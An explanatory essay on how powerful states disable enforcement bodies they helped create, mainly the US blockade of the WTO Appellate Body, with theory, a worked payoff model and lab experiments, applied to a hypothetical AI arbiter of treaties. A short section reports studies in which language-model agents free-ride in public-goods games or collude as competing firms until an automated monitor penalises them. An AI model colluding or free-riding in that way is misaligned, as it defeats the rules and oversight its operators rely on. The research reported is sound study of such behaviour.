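# How powerful states disable the enforcement bodies they helped create, and what this implies for an AI arbiter

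## What a shared enforcement body depends on

States that make an agreement sometimes also create an enforcement body, which is a court, council, tribunal or panel that judges whether they keep the agreement, imposes penalties, or does both. The body can work only while states supply it with judges, money and legal authority. A powerful state can disable the body, which means stopping its work without formally abolishing it, by withholding some of these.

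The World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members trade under common rules, has had no working appeal court for almost seven years. On 24 November 2026 the members met as the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), which sets up panels to hear disputes, adopts their rulings and appoints the appeal judges. Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that they start filling the empty seats on the Appellate Body, the seven-seat court that used to hear appeals. The United States did not support the proposal, and it failed. More than 25 members then spoke in favour of it, according to the WTO secretariat's summary of the meeting, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States complains that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that the agreements do not contain. At the October meeting it had counted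 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

About four-fifths of the membership backed the proposal, and one objection defeated it. Any of the 166 members could legally have done the same, but a small trading state that kept objecting for seven years would probably have faced more pressure than it could withstand. The objector's power therefore matters as well as the rule that lets one member block a proposal. A dominant member is a state that can defy or damage an enforcement body and bear consequences that most members could not.

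### Why states create enforcement bodies

There is no world government above states, so it is not obvious why a state would accept a judge it cannot control. Two pairs of American law professors debated this in the same law review in 2005.

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, argue that tribunals have the modest role of supplying neutral information. Their example is a treaty that sets the border between two states along a river. Each state would like some land on the far bank, but both stay on their own side because they will remain neighbors and each expects the other to retaliate. The treaty therefore holds without a tribunal. A tribunal becomes useful when the states interpret the treaty differently or disagree about the facts. For example, the river may have shifted, and both states may claim the land between its old and new courses. A neutral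 ruling can then break the impasse.

Posner and Yoo argued that states do best when they keep some control over the judges. In what they call a dependent tribunal, the parties pick the judges for one dispute and will not pick them again if they dislike the result. In an independent tribunal, the judges have fixed terms and protected pay. The tribunal also has compulsory jurisdiction, which means it can hear a case against a state without fresh consent if the state accepted this in advance. Posner and Yoo expected independent tribunals to do worse, since their judges may rule against what the states want and "nothing prevents disputants from ignoring them".

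Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, replied that a tribunal's independence makes a state's promise believable. With an independent tribunal, a breach is more likely to come to light, and others are more likely to label it correctly. The state at fault suffers material and reputational harm in the short run, but in the long run the agreement is worth more to all its parties, including that state. They also noted that in Posner and Yoo's own table, the three tribunals that scored highest on both independence and effectiveness were the European Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights and the WTO Appellate Body.

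The Appellate Body's later history partly supports both sides. A state that objected to its rulings disabled it, much as one would expect from Posner and Yoo's argument. But 132 members keep asking for it back, which is hard to explain unless they value the sort of commitment that Helfer and Slaughter described. *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the loss in those terms, stating that since 11 December 2019 the WTO has no longer guaranteed a binding and impartial resolution of trade disputes.

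In Helfer and Slaughter's theory of "constrained independence," states set up a formally independent tribunal but keep structural and political means of restraining it. A dominant member that wants to stop the tribunal can use those same means.

### Judging a breach and carrying out a penalty

A domestic court can count on police and bailiffs, but international bodies mostly judge and leave the penalty to someone else, usually states. Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) showed this in *Outcasting* across fields as different as trade, the post and the protection of the ozone layer. States usually punish a rule-breaker by shutting it out of some benefit of cooperation, which Hathaway and Shapiro call outcasting, rather than by using physical force.

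The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) sets out how disputes are decided and rulings enforced. A panel, normally of three people, hears the case and reports. Once the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) adopts the report, the losing state has a reasonable period to change its measure. If an arbitrator sets that period, the guideline is at most 15 months. If the loser misses the deadline, the winner can seek compensation, which is voluntary. If they haven't agreed on compensation within 20 days after the deadline, the winner may ask the DSB for permission to suspend trade concessions, for instance by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation has to match the harm, and the loser can take the amount to arbitration. The winning state carries out the retaliation at its own customs posts, and the WTO itself never collects or withholds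 anything.

The DSB cannot adopt a panel report until any appeal is over. While the Appellate Body has no members, it cannot complete appeals, so a losing state can keep a ruling from becoming binding by filing one, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void.

The United Nations Charter also separates the two jobs. Each member undertakes to comply with judgments of the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, in cases to which it is a party. If the loser does not comply, the other side may turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary". When the Council orders economic sanctions, the members have to apply them. The drafters wanted members to make armed forces available to the Council under special agreements, but the members never made those agreements.

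Hathaway and Shapiro list outcasting's bias towards the powerful as one of its limits. A small economy that raises tariffs on a very large one may hurt its own importers more than its target. A dominant member could therefore withstand the penalty, but it still has reason to stop the judges. Perhaps a finding of breach does harm in itself, as Helfer and Slaughter would predict. A plainer reason is that WTO members are not allowed to retaliate until they have been through the procedure, so stopping the judges also prevents lawful retaliation.

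### Five things the body needs

An enforcement body needs five things that it cannot produce by itself. A strong state can stop it at any of them:

- People in its seats. The United States blocks every appointment to the WTO Appellate Body.
- A mandate in force. Russia's veto in 2024 ended the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea.
- Jurisdiction over the parties. The United States rejected the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities, and campaigned to keep its citizens out of the court's reach, as Posner and Yoo recount.
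- Money and services. The United States has also put sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, which makes banks and suppliers wary of dealing with them.
- Parties or third states that carry out its rulings. The International Court of Justice ruled against the United States several times over the execution of foreign nationals, yet American courts and state governments long refused to delay such executions.

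Because the body needs all five, an opponent can disable it by cutting off only one. Domestic courts have a similar weakness. Posner and Yoo observe that a political community can remove its judges, deprive them of funds, change their jurisdiction or appoint new ones. But within a state, usually only a government or a legislature can do these things. Between states there is no legislature, and a single member can sometimes do them alone or get the same effect by refusing to act.

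Drafters can protect one stage of a dispute system from obstruction and leave the next exposed, as they did in the WTO Understanding. If the two sides in a dispute cannot agree on panelists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose, and the Director-General then has 10 days to name the panel. The Director-General is acting here as an appointing authority, an outside person or office that fills a seat when the parties do not, so a state cannot escape a panel by quarrelling over names. The Understanding provides no appointing authority for the Appellate Body. It requires that "vacancies shall be filled as they arise", and Colombia's group still relies on that sentence, but nobody outside the DSB has the power to act on it.

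The General Assembly decides how much each UN member pays towards the organisation's expenses. A member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the Assembly but keeps any vote it has in the Security Council, so the penalty is mild for a permanent member of the Council.

### How the members decide

Whether one state can block appointments to an enforcement body, the renewal of its mandate or its funding depends largely on the decision rule. Suppose a body has five member states, A to E, and one judge, whose term is about to end. A, B, C and D want to reappoint her, but E objects.

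| Rule | When a decision passes | Result when E objects |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No member present formally objects | Fails |
| Negative consensus | Always, unless every member present agrees to reject it | Passes; E would need A, B, C and D to join it |
| Majority vote | More than half of the votes cast are in favour | Passes, 4 to 1 |
| Veto | It has enough votes and no member with a veto votes against it | Fails if E has a veto; passes if only A has one |

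The table doesn't show what happens to the judge when the members fail to reach a decision. That depends on the default rule. Suppose decisions require consensus and E has objected. If the judge's term lapses by default, the seat becomes empty and E need do nothing more. If the judge instead stays until the members agree on a successor, E needs every other member's agreement to replace her.

Actual treaties mix decision rules. In the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body, a decision has consensus if no member present formally objects, so silence and absence both count as agreement. This rule governs appointments to the Appellate Body, which means any member present can block them. The Dispute Settlement Understanding uses negative consensus for setting up a panel, adopting a report and authorising retaliation. To stop any of these, a losing state would have to persuade every other member present,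 including its opponent, so in practice the decisions are automatic.

Under *Article IX Decision-Making* of the WTO's founding agreement, members who cannot reach consensus decide by majority vote, with one vote each, "except as otherwise provided". The Understanding provides otherwise for the DSB, which decides by consensus. There are now many proposals to change the consensus rule. *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, sorts them into four groups and examines what legal step each would require, from an amendment of the founding agreement to an arrangement outside it.

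The WTO's ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, such as software downloads and e-books, illustrates the effect of a default rule. Members first agreed to the ban in 1998. It lapsed on 30 March 2026, when a ministerial conference in Cameroon ended without consensus, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Because the ban would end unless members agreed to keep it, states that wanted to be free to charge duties did not have to win a vote to end it.

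The UN General Assembly decides ordinary questions by a majority of members present and voting, and important ones, including the budget, by a two-thirds majority. In the Security Council, non-procedural decisions need nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto them. These five include the states most able to ignore the Council's decisions. The power to block is more widely held in the WTO, where any member can block an appointment.

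### What an AI arbiter is

An AI arbiter is an AI system that rival parties build jointly to judge whether they are complying with their agreement. In some versions it also carries out the penalties. As far as the public record shows, no AI system enforces a treaty between states today. There are only written proposals, so there is no record of how a dominant member responds when an AI arbiter rules against it. The closest precedents are courts and councils. Rivals built some of them together, and powerful members have had decades to find their weak points.

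Software has no four-year term or salary, so an AI arbiter may have no exact counterpart to a court that slowly loses its judges as their terms expire. But it would run on hardware in some country's territory, and it would need electricity, information about what the parties are doing, and people with the authority to repair and update it. The parties would have to settle these arrangements under some decision rule.

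An AI arbiter that only judged would rely on states to act on its findings, as a WTO panel does. The history of courts is a weaker guide to an arbiter that could also impose penalties directly, because states have mostly kept judging and enforcing separate.

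## Models and laboratory experiments on when a strong member stays bound

The United States could have blocked appointments to the WTO Appellate Body from the start, yet for about two decades it mostly allowed them. Any explanation of why strong states disable enforcement bodies must also cover why they leave them alone for years. Political scientists have studied when a dominant member benefits from staying bound, sometimes with formal models. Economists have studied related questions by paying students to play games in which they can punish one another.

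### Why a leading state accepts limits

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, studies the period after a major war, when the winner suddenly holds far more power than any other state. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to use its position to build a lasting order that they accept. To build that order, it has to calm their fear of being dominated or abandoned, and Ikenberry argues that joint institutions do this. The leader accepts some limits on how it uses its power, which he calls strategic restraint. In exchange, the weaker states commit themselves to rules that suit the leader and that should outlast its advantage.

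He compares this to a constitution. Constitutional orders, in his phrase, "limit the returns to power", so a party that loses an election can accept the result because the winner cannot use one victory to take everything permanently.

Ikenberry expects the bargain to work better when the gap in power is large, because the leader then has more to offer and the others have more reason to want protection. He also expects democracy to help, because foreign governments can watch a democracy make its decisions and can lobby it, which gives them better grounds to believe its promises. In 1815 the victors over Napoleon discussed a general security guarantee, but it failed, mainly because the states could not make binding commitments. Ikenberry thinks a deal was within reach in 1919 and that President Wilson's stubbornness helped to lose it. The settlement of 1945 fits his theory best, although even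 then the United States tried to bind others while staying as free as it could.

Three settlements are a small sample, and the best case has a rival explanation, since a common enemy also held the Western states together during the Cold War. Ikenberry acknowledges this but points out that their institutions survived the Soviet collapse. Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* praises the book but doubts its central idea of "binding institutions", such as NATO and the WTO. The WTO's later loss of its appeal court strengthens his doubt. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After victory* (2019) revisits the argument in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China.

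Rival powers that wanted to share an enforcement body would probably meet neither of Ikenberry's conditions. They would be closer to equal in power than the United States and Western Europe were in 1945, and some of them might not be democracies.

### Formal rules and informal control

In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone (2011) suggests that a leading state like Ikenberry's, which accepts limits on its power, is bound by them mainly in ordinary times. He argues that international organisations have formal rules, such as voting procedures, alongside informal practices that let the strongest members take control when they care intensely about an outcome. A state with an attractive outside option, meaning a good result it can get by acting without the organisation, cannot credibly promise to follow the rules at such moments, but the informal practices keep it in the organisation. Weaker members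 put up with occasional exceptions because the organisation is worth more to them with the strong state in it.

His main case is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions. Stone argues that the IMF's weak Executive Board and strong management leave the United States a back channel. He uses his model to predict that American influence will show up when the United States wants an exception to the rules, when the borrower is an important country, and when that country needs money urgently. He tests these predictions on the IMF's records of the conditions it waived or changed and the loan programmes it suspended.

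Informal control by the strongest member weakens an organisation's legitimacy, which Stone defines by whether members take part voluntarily, because each exception made for that member gives the others less reason to do so. He thinks this is how the IMF lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. The Security Council had the opposite problem. It did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, and the United States bypassed it. Stone expected that a declining United States would need to show more restraint to keep international organisations legitimate. He also warned that it might become more tempted to exploit its remaining influence, and he already saw "striking evidence" of damage in the IMF and the WTO.

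The argument may apply less well to courts, because a court that publishes its reasons cannot excuse one party as quietly as a lender can waive a loan condition. A dominant member with an urgent interest in a case therefore has fewer options short of defying or disabling the court.

Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) uses a formal model to study how a strong state's outside option affects what happens inside a body. According to Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013), he began with the large increase in cooperation through the UN Security Council after the Cold War. It was not obvious why the five permanent members used their vetoes less, since they still had them.

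Suppose the United States wants to intervene somewhere at strength 10, and another permanent member of the Security Council wants no intervention at all. If the United States can't act without the Council, the other member can veto the intervention and keep it at 0. But if the United States would otherwise go ahead with its allies at strength 8, a veto leads to an intervention at 8, so the other member does better by accepting a resolution at strength 6. The United States also gains if the Council's approval is worth more to it than the two points it gives up. The other member can still use its veto, but the veto gives it less influence once the strongest member can act without the Council.

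Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that a state that can act alone may still make concessions to win an international body's approval because that approval gives others information. Foreign leaders and their publics cannot be sure what a powerful state intends or what its policy will lead to. If a body whose members have varied interests backs the policy, they can infer that its aims are limited and its effects tolerable, and they are more likely to support it. This inference works only if the body might have refused. A dominant member therefore has some reason to leave the body independent, since others would learn little from the approval of a body it fully controlled.

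### What states can ask of judges

A dominant member that wants to keep a court but lose fewer cases may put pressure on the judges. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack, in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), argued that the design of a court determines how well this works. They named three values:

- Independence is the judges' freedom to decide on the facts and the law without outside influence, for instance from powerful states.
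- Accountability means that states have a check on individual judges, chiefly through reappointment.
- Transparency means that outsiders can tell how each judge voted, usually from signed separate opinions.

Dunoff and Pollack claimed that a court can maximise at most two of judicial independence, accountability and transparency. A judge who needs a second term and whose votes are public knows that a state that dislikes those votes can oppose her reappointment. Designers can protect her by keeping votes secret, as the European Union's Court of Justice does by publishing no dissents. They can also give judges a single term, as at the European Court of Human Rights and the International Criminal Court, where it lasts nine years. The International Court of Justice has both renewable terms and signed opinions, which leaves its judges more exposed to this pressure.

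Hillman, a former member of the Appellate Body, agreed in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* (2017) that independence should come first, but she found the scheme too simple. It gives each court one score for accountability without specifying to whom the judges are accountable. At the WTO, any member could block a reappointment, and a judge's home state could decline to renominate that judge. Hillman argued that judges who answer to many states about equally have less to fear from any one of them. She also thought that a court which regularly publishes anonymous dissents should count as transparent, since the arguments matter more than the names.

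But anonymity gives judges limited protection on a small bench. Three Appellate Body members heard each appeal, and Dunoff and Pollack observed that states could easily guess who had written a dissent. When the United States blocked the reappointment of the Korean judge Seung Wha Chang in 2016, it cited four cases he had helped decide.

Keller and Meier (2017), in *Independence and Impartiality in the Judicial Trilemma*, objected to the definition of independence. They argued that independence does not guarantee impartiality, because a judge free of all pressure may still read the law through her own ideology, and that some outside influence, such as a good argument from counsel, is proper. They also argued that a single term does not remove every threat. At the European Court of Human Rights, where Keller was then a judge, judges had immunity only for their official acts, so their home states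 could prosecute them for other things, and some former judges had come under pressure over their work on the bench. They therefore wanted stronger immunity, though not for every kind of offence.

Hillman proposed a longer, non-renewable term and other ways for states to object to rulings, such as adopting their own authoritative interpretations of the treaties. This would protect a sitting judge, but a member could still block her successor. The trilemma explains how states influence judges much better than it explains what happens when a state wants no judges at all.

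### Promises a growing state cannot make

The commitment problem comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. He found two convincing answers. States may have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer.

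The usual example is a rising state beside a declining one. Matthew Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2013) that the rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. Both know that the promise will be worthless once the balance has shifted, so the declining state may attack while it still can. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism lies behind several situations that Fearon had treated separately, including preventive war, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and disputes over territory that would itself change who is stronger. In each, bargaining can fail because of a large, rapid shift in power to come. If the shift is small or slow, the rising state can compensate the other side along the way.

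An enforcement body is meant to make such promises believable, but the rising state's promise to obey the body has the same weakness. A state may sincerely accept a court while it needs the court's protection, then no longer need that protection ten years later. Its partners can foresee this, so they may refuse to join or ask for most of their benefits before the balance of power changes.

Ikenberry's leading state is in the opposite position. It expects its advantage to fade and wants to lock in the rules while it is ahead. He notes that this makes it puzzling why weaker states would agree, since they might get a better deal by waiting if they expect the leader to decline. A leader that fears decline and a challenger that expects to rise may therefore agree most easily when neither is sure which of them will be stronger.

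Kocher reports that Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reject the usual account of preventive war, concluding that the classic commitment problem cannot explain it and that any explanation must include uncertainty. A state that openly builds up its power risks being attacked, and that threat can deter it from starting the build-up. The danger of war is greater when other states cannot tell whether a build-up is happening. They treat the 2003 invasion of Iraq as such a case, because the American government believed in a weapons programme that did not exist. On this view, monitoring, like enforcement, protects an agreement, at least where inspectors can find the source of the rising state's power.

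A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to AI and claims, without a new test, that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. If AI could shift power as quickly as the post's author fears, Powell's condition would be met, and the parties to an AI agreement would have reason to doubt each other's promises.

### A worked example

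A small calculation can combine these arguments. The numbers are made up, and the calculation does not come from any of the works above.

Each year the body is worth *b* to the dominant member, for instance because others keep their side of the agreement. With probability *p*, the body rules against the member and the member loses *l*. If the member disables the body, it loses *c* once and then gets *a* every year from its outside option. The member values next year's gains and losses at *d* times this year's, where *d* is the discount factor. At *d* = 0.9, a steady income of 1 a year is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

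Keeping the body is worth (*b* − *pl*)/(1 − *d*), and disabling it is worth *a*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. After multiplying both by (1 − *d*), the member keeps the body if

*b* − *pl* ≥ *a* − (1 − *d*)*c*.

Let *b* = 10, *p* = 0.5, *l* = 8 and *d* = 0.9. The body is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 a year, or 60 in total.

| Outside option *a* | Cost of disabling *c* | Value of keeping | Value of disabling | Result |
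|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 | 60 | 70 − 12 = 58 | Keeps the body |
| 7 | 2 | 60 | 70 − 2 = 68 | Disables it |
| 8 | 12 | 60 | 80 − 12 = 68 | Disables it |

In the first row, the member would get 7 a year without the body and 6 with it, so only the cost of disabling the body holds the member back. That cost has to be at least 10. If the outside option rises from 7 to 8, the cost has to be at least 20, so a fairly small improvement in what the member can get alone doubles the protection the body needs.

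Judges can also change the result by changing *p*. With *a* = 7 and *c* = 12, the member tolerates losing up to 52.5% of the time. If *a* rises to 8, it tolerates only 40%. As the outside option grows, judges who want the court to survive may therefore start ruling for the strong member more often, even if no one threatens them openly.

In this model, a more patient member has more reason to disable the body, because a one-off cost matters less to a member that looks further ahead. In many other models of repeated cooperation, patient players behave better because they have more to lose from retaliation. At *d* = 0.95, the body is worth 120 to the member and disabling it at *c* = 12 brings 140 − 12 = 128, so the member disables it. A lasting penalty would still deter a patient member. If the other states took 1.2 a year from the member for as long as the body stayed disabled, its outside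 option would fall from 7 to 5.8 a year, and it would keep the body at either discount factor.

The commitment problem appears when the outside option grows. Suppose that *a* is 7 this year and everyone knows it will be 8 from next year on, with *c* = 12 and *d* = 0.9. Disabling the body now is worth 7 + 0.9 × 80 − 12 = 67. Waiting a year and then disabling it is worth 6 + 0.9 × 68 = 67.2, and keeping it for good is worth only 60. The member complies this year and disables the body next year, so the others cannot use its compliance in the first year to predict what it will do in the second.

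The inequality also assumes that the member decides before it knows whether it will lose. If it instead expects an adverse ruling and can prevent the ruling by disabling the body, the calculation changes. With *a* = 7 and *c* = 12, staying gives it 10 − 8 = 2 this year and 0.9 × 60 = 54 afterwards, for a total of 56, while disabling the body still gives it 58. So a member that would stay if it didn't know the outcome will leave when it knows it will lose. To keep it from leaving then, *c* has to be at least 14. A rule that keeps pending cases going after a member has turned against the body would remove this extra incentive to leave.

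The calculation lets the member choose only between keeping the body and disabling it, while Stone's strong states often stay and obtain exceptions. It holds *b* fixed, although on Stone's account repeated exceptions should reduce it. It assumes that the other states do nothing, when they might offer concessions or build a substitute. It also treats a state as one person with settled preferences, although a new government may value the same court very differently. Nobody can measure these quantities for an actual treaty, so the inequality can show whether each factor makes disabling the body more or less likely, but it cannot predict when a member will act.

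### Experiments on choosing to be punished

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so they are known. Most of the relevant experiments use a public goods game, in which each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the group, regardless of who contributed. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by keeping their tokens and still taking a share of the pot. Contributions usually fall over repeated rounds unless players can punish each other.

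In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach report an experiment with 84 participants and 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player chose between a group whose members could punish and reward each other and a group whose members could not, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, a player could spend one token to take three from another player or to give another player one. Only a little over a third chose that group at first. By the last round more than nine in ten were in it, and they contributed nearly everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

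The result supports the idea that people come to accept enforcement once they have seen what happens without it. But all the players had the same power, and anyone could change groups at no cost. The players also did the punishing themselves, so the experiment had no independent judge.

Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl tested an arrangement closer to a treaty in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Players in groups of four first decided whether to take part in a sanctioning institution, which was then created only if everyone who wanted to take part voted for it. Its members had to contribute everything, but players who had stayed out could contribute as much or as little as they liked and still share the pot.

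This is awkward because a player who stays out while the others join earns more than one who joins. In one version of the game, each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every player. With 20 tokens each and no contributions, everybody keeps 20. If all four join, each gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If three join, each member gets 0.4 × 60 = 24, less a share of the cost of running the institution. The outsider also gets 24 but keeps its own 20, for a total of 44. The three members still do better than with no institution, so players who cared only about their own earnings could accept it.

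In practice, most of the institutions that players created included all four of them, and players often voted down an institution that would have earned its members money but left someone out. Kosfeld and colleagues attributed this to a dislike of unequal results. If governments feel the same way, they could refuse to create a body that would benefit them because one power stayed out. States do sometimes go ahead anyway, as when they set up the International Criminal Court without the United States. Perhaps governments mind a free rider less than the students in the experiment did, or perhaps they hope the absent state will join later.

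In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (2010), Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace ran an experiment in which the same spending on punishment did more damage when it came from a strong player than from a weak one. These unequal groups cooperated about as well, and were about as efficient, as groups of equals whose punishments were as effective on average. Strong players contributed about as much as weak ones, but they punished more and earned more.

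Inequality alone did not ruin cooperation, which is mildly encouraging for a body with a dominant member. But the strong players here only had more power within the system. They could not abolish the punishment stage or stop others from using it, and they had no outside option. A closer test would let one player pay a fixed cost to switch off punishment for everyone, and would vary that cost and the player's potential earnings afterwards, much like *c* and *a* in the example above.

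### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to run similar games with language models in place of people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the public goods game in which players choose between institutions. Each agent decided whether to spend its own resources rewarding cooperation or penalising free riders.

Some models built up high cooperation and kept it, some fluctuated, some cooperated less over time, and some stuck to a fixed strategy whatever happened. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did worse than several ordinary ones, and OpenAI's o1 series in particular struggled to cooperate. A possible explanation is that a model reasoning carefully about a single round correctly concludes that free riding is its best choice in that round, and acts on that conclusion. The o1 models date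 from 2024, and newer systems may behave differently.

*Institutional AI* (2026) tested enforcement by a system separate from the players. Its language-model agents ran competing firms that could earn more by colluding. In one condition, the agents received only a written instruction not to collude. In another, an automated system monitored them for signs of coordination and applied penalties from a public list of rules. Collusion fell sharply under the automated penalties, while the written instruction made no reliable difference. This design is closer to an AI arbiter than the public goods games are, but the agents could not switch off the system that penalized them.

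### How far the players can stand in for states

A student in these experiments can lose perhaps the price of a few meals, while a government may see its security at stake. Governments also have advisers, answer to voters and may have years to decide. They know whom they are dealing with and remember past disputes, whereas laboratory players are usually anonymous. Some of these differences might make states more cooperative than students and others less, so one cannot simply scale the experimental percentages up or down to apply them to states.

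A more basic difference is that laboratory players, unlike states, have an authority above them. When one participant spends tokens to punish another, the experimenter's software deducts tokens from the target, who cannot refuse the deduction or shut the software down. The experiments are therefore fair evidence on whether people will choose enforcement that works and which partners they insist on including, but poor evidence on whether a strong party will let enforcement continue against it.

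AI agents are a weaker substitute for governments than students are. They have no money or territory to lose, and many of them were probably trained on descriptions of these games. Small changes in the instructions can also alter their behaviour. But the experiments are more directly useful for designing an AI arbiter, because the arbiter would itself be an AI system. If models differ as much in how readily they punish as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found, the choice of model would affect how often the arbiter ruled against a strong member and how heavily it punished. Rival powers would then have as much reason to fight over the choice of model as they now have to fight over who sits on a court.

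## How the United States stopped the WTO Appellate Body

The United States stopped the Appellate Body by refusing to agree to new judges and waiting for the sitting judges' terms to end. It did not have to leave the WTO, withhold money or win over any other member.

### The appointment rule

Article 2.4 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding generally requires the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) to decide by consensus. The articles on individual disputes use negative consensus instead, but Article 17, which creates the Appellate Body, makes no such exception for appointments.

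| Decision | Article | What one member can do by objecting |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a panel | 6.1 | Delay it until the next meeting at which the complainant asks |
| Adopt a panel report | 16.4 | Nothing, though an appeal by either side stops adoption until it is over |
| Appoint an Appellate Body member | 17.2, under the general rule in 2.4 | Stop it, as often as the member likes |
| Adopt an appeal ruling | 17.14 | Nothing |
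| Authorise retaliation | 22.6 | Nothing, though the loser can send the amount to arbitration |

The exceptions were a response to the system before 1995. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty on which the WTO was built, members adopted panel reports by consensus, so the losing state could veto the ruling against it (Okim and Akpamgbo, 2025, *The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*). The drafters of the Understanding removed that veto but still required consensus for appointments, perhaps because an appointment has no losing side with an obvious reason to obstruct it.

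The seven judges hear cases in threes. They serve four-year terms, and the DSB can reappoint them once. When a term ends, the seat stays empty until the members agree on someone to fill it. Judges of the International Court of Justice, by contrast, remain in office under its Statute until their places have been filled. Under a similar rule, an American refusal to fill seats on the Appellate Body would have left the sitting judges on the bench.

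A country can delay a WTO panel by objecting to it, but only once. In September 2026 Brazil and the United States held talks on extra American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent on Brazilian goods, but did not reach a settlement. The United States had imposed the duties under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which allows it to retaliate against foreign practices that it considers unfair. Brazil asked the DSB for a panel on 24 November and the United States objected, according to the WTO secretariat. If Brazil repeats the request at a later meeting, the DSB will set up the panel unless its members decide by consensus not to.

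Russia has already gone through both steps in its case against the European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism, a charge on imports whose production emits a lot of carbon. Russia asked for talks in May 2025, but the EU refused because of the invasion of Ukraine, according to Swissinfo's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia*. When Russia requested a panel in July 2026, the EU objected, as EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026) records. Russia asked again on 25 September and got its panel, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026).

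At the same September meeting, the United States refused for the 100th time to let members start choosing Appellate Body judges. Russia, which had little support among members, obtained a panel even though the EU opposed it, but some 130 members could not start the selection because the United States objected.

The United States keeps refusing a modest proposal to begin selecting Appellate Body judges. *U.S. continues block of Appellate Body appointments*, a 2019 trade press report, describes a version that asked members to create a selection committee, nominate candidates within 30 days and receive the committee's recommendations within 60. The United States rejected individual judges before 2017, but by refusing this proposal it has kept the search for candidates from starting.

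The running total of refusals is a fair measure of persistence, but it mostly tracks how often the DSB meets. The 90th refusal came on 26 September 2025 (Kanth, 2025, *WTO: US blocks Appellate Body appointments*) and the 98th on 23 June 2026 (Kanth, 2026, *Trade: US again extends Appellate Body paralysis*). Between the 90th refusal and the 102nd, the group behind the proposal grew from 130 members to 132, but this did not change the result.

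### How the seats emptied

The United States began refusing all appointments to the Appellate Body in 2017, and it had acted against individual judges before that. In December 2019, the Appellate Body became too small to hear new appeals. News reports often date the blockade only from that month. For example, McLoone (2026), covering the 100th refusal for the legal news service Law360, called it a "six-year blockade".

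In 2011 the Obama administration declined to back Jennifer Hillman, the American judge, for a second term. Okim and Akpamgbo treat this as the start of the story, though the United States did not need the consensus rule to drop its own national. The DSB filled her seat with another American, Thomas Graham.

The Obama administration went further in May 2016, when it blocked the reappointment of Korea's Seung Wha Chang. One of its complaints was that most of the Appellate Body's reasoning in a case about Argentine financial services had been unnecessary to the result. The six other judges wrote to the DSB, warning that linking a reappointment to particular cases could damage trust in their independence. The United States was still willing to fill empty seats, and that November it joined the consensus to appoint Hong Zhao of China and Hyun Chong Kim of Korea, who took Chang's place. WTO members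 have not appointed anyone to the Appellate Body since.

At the start of 2017 the Appellate Body had all seven judges. Two of them would finish their second terms that year, and for some months WTO members argued about whether to fill the two seats together or separately. By the end of August the United States was blocking any selection until members dealt with its complaint about judges who kept hearing appeals after their terms had ended.

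| Date | Who left | Judges remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández (Mexico), at the end of his second term | 6 |
| 1 August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim (Korea), who resigned to become trade minister | 5 |
| 11 December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche (Belgium), at the end of his second term | 4 |
| 30 September 2018 | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing (Mauritius), after the United States refused him a second term | 3 |
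| 10 December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia (India) and Thomas Graham (United States), at the end of their second terms | 1 |
| 30 November 2020 | Hong Zhao (China), at the end of her first term | 0 |

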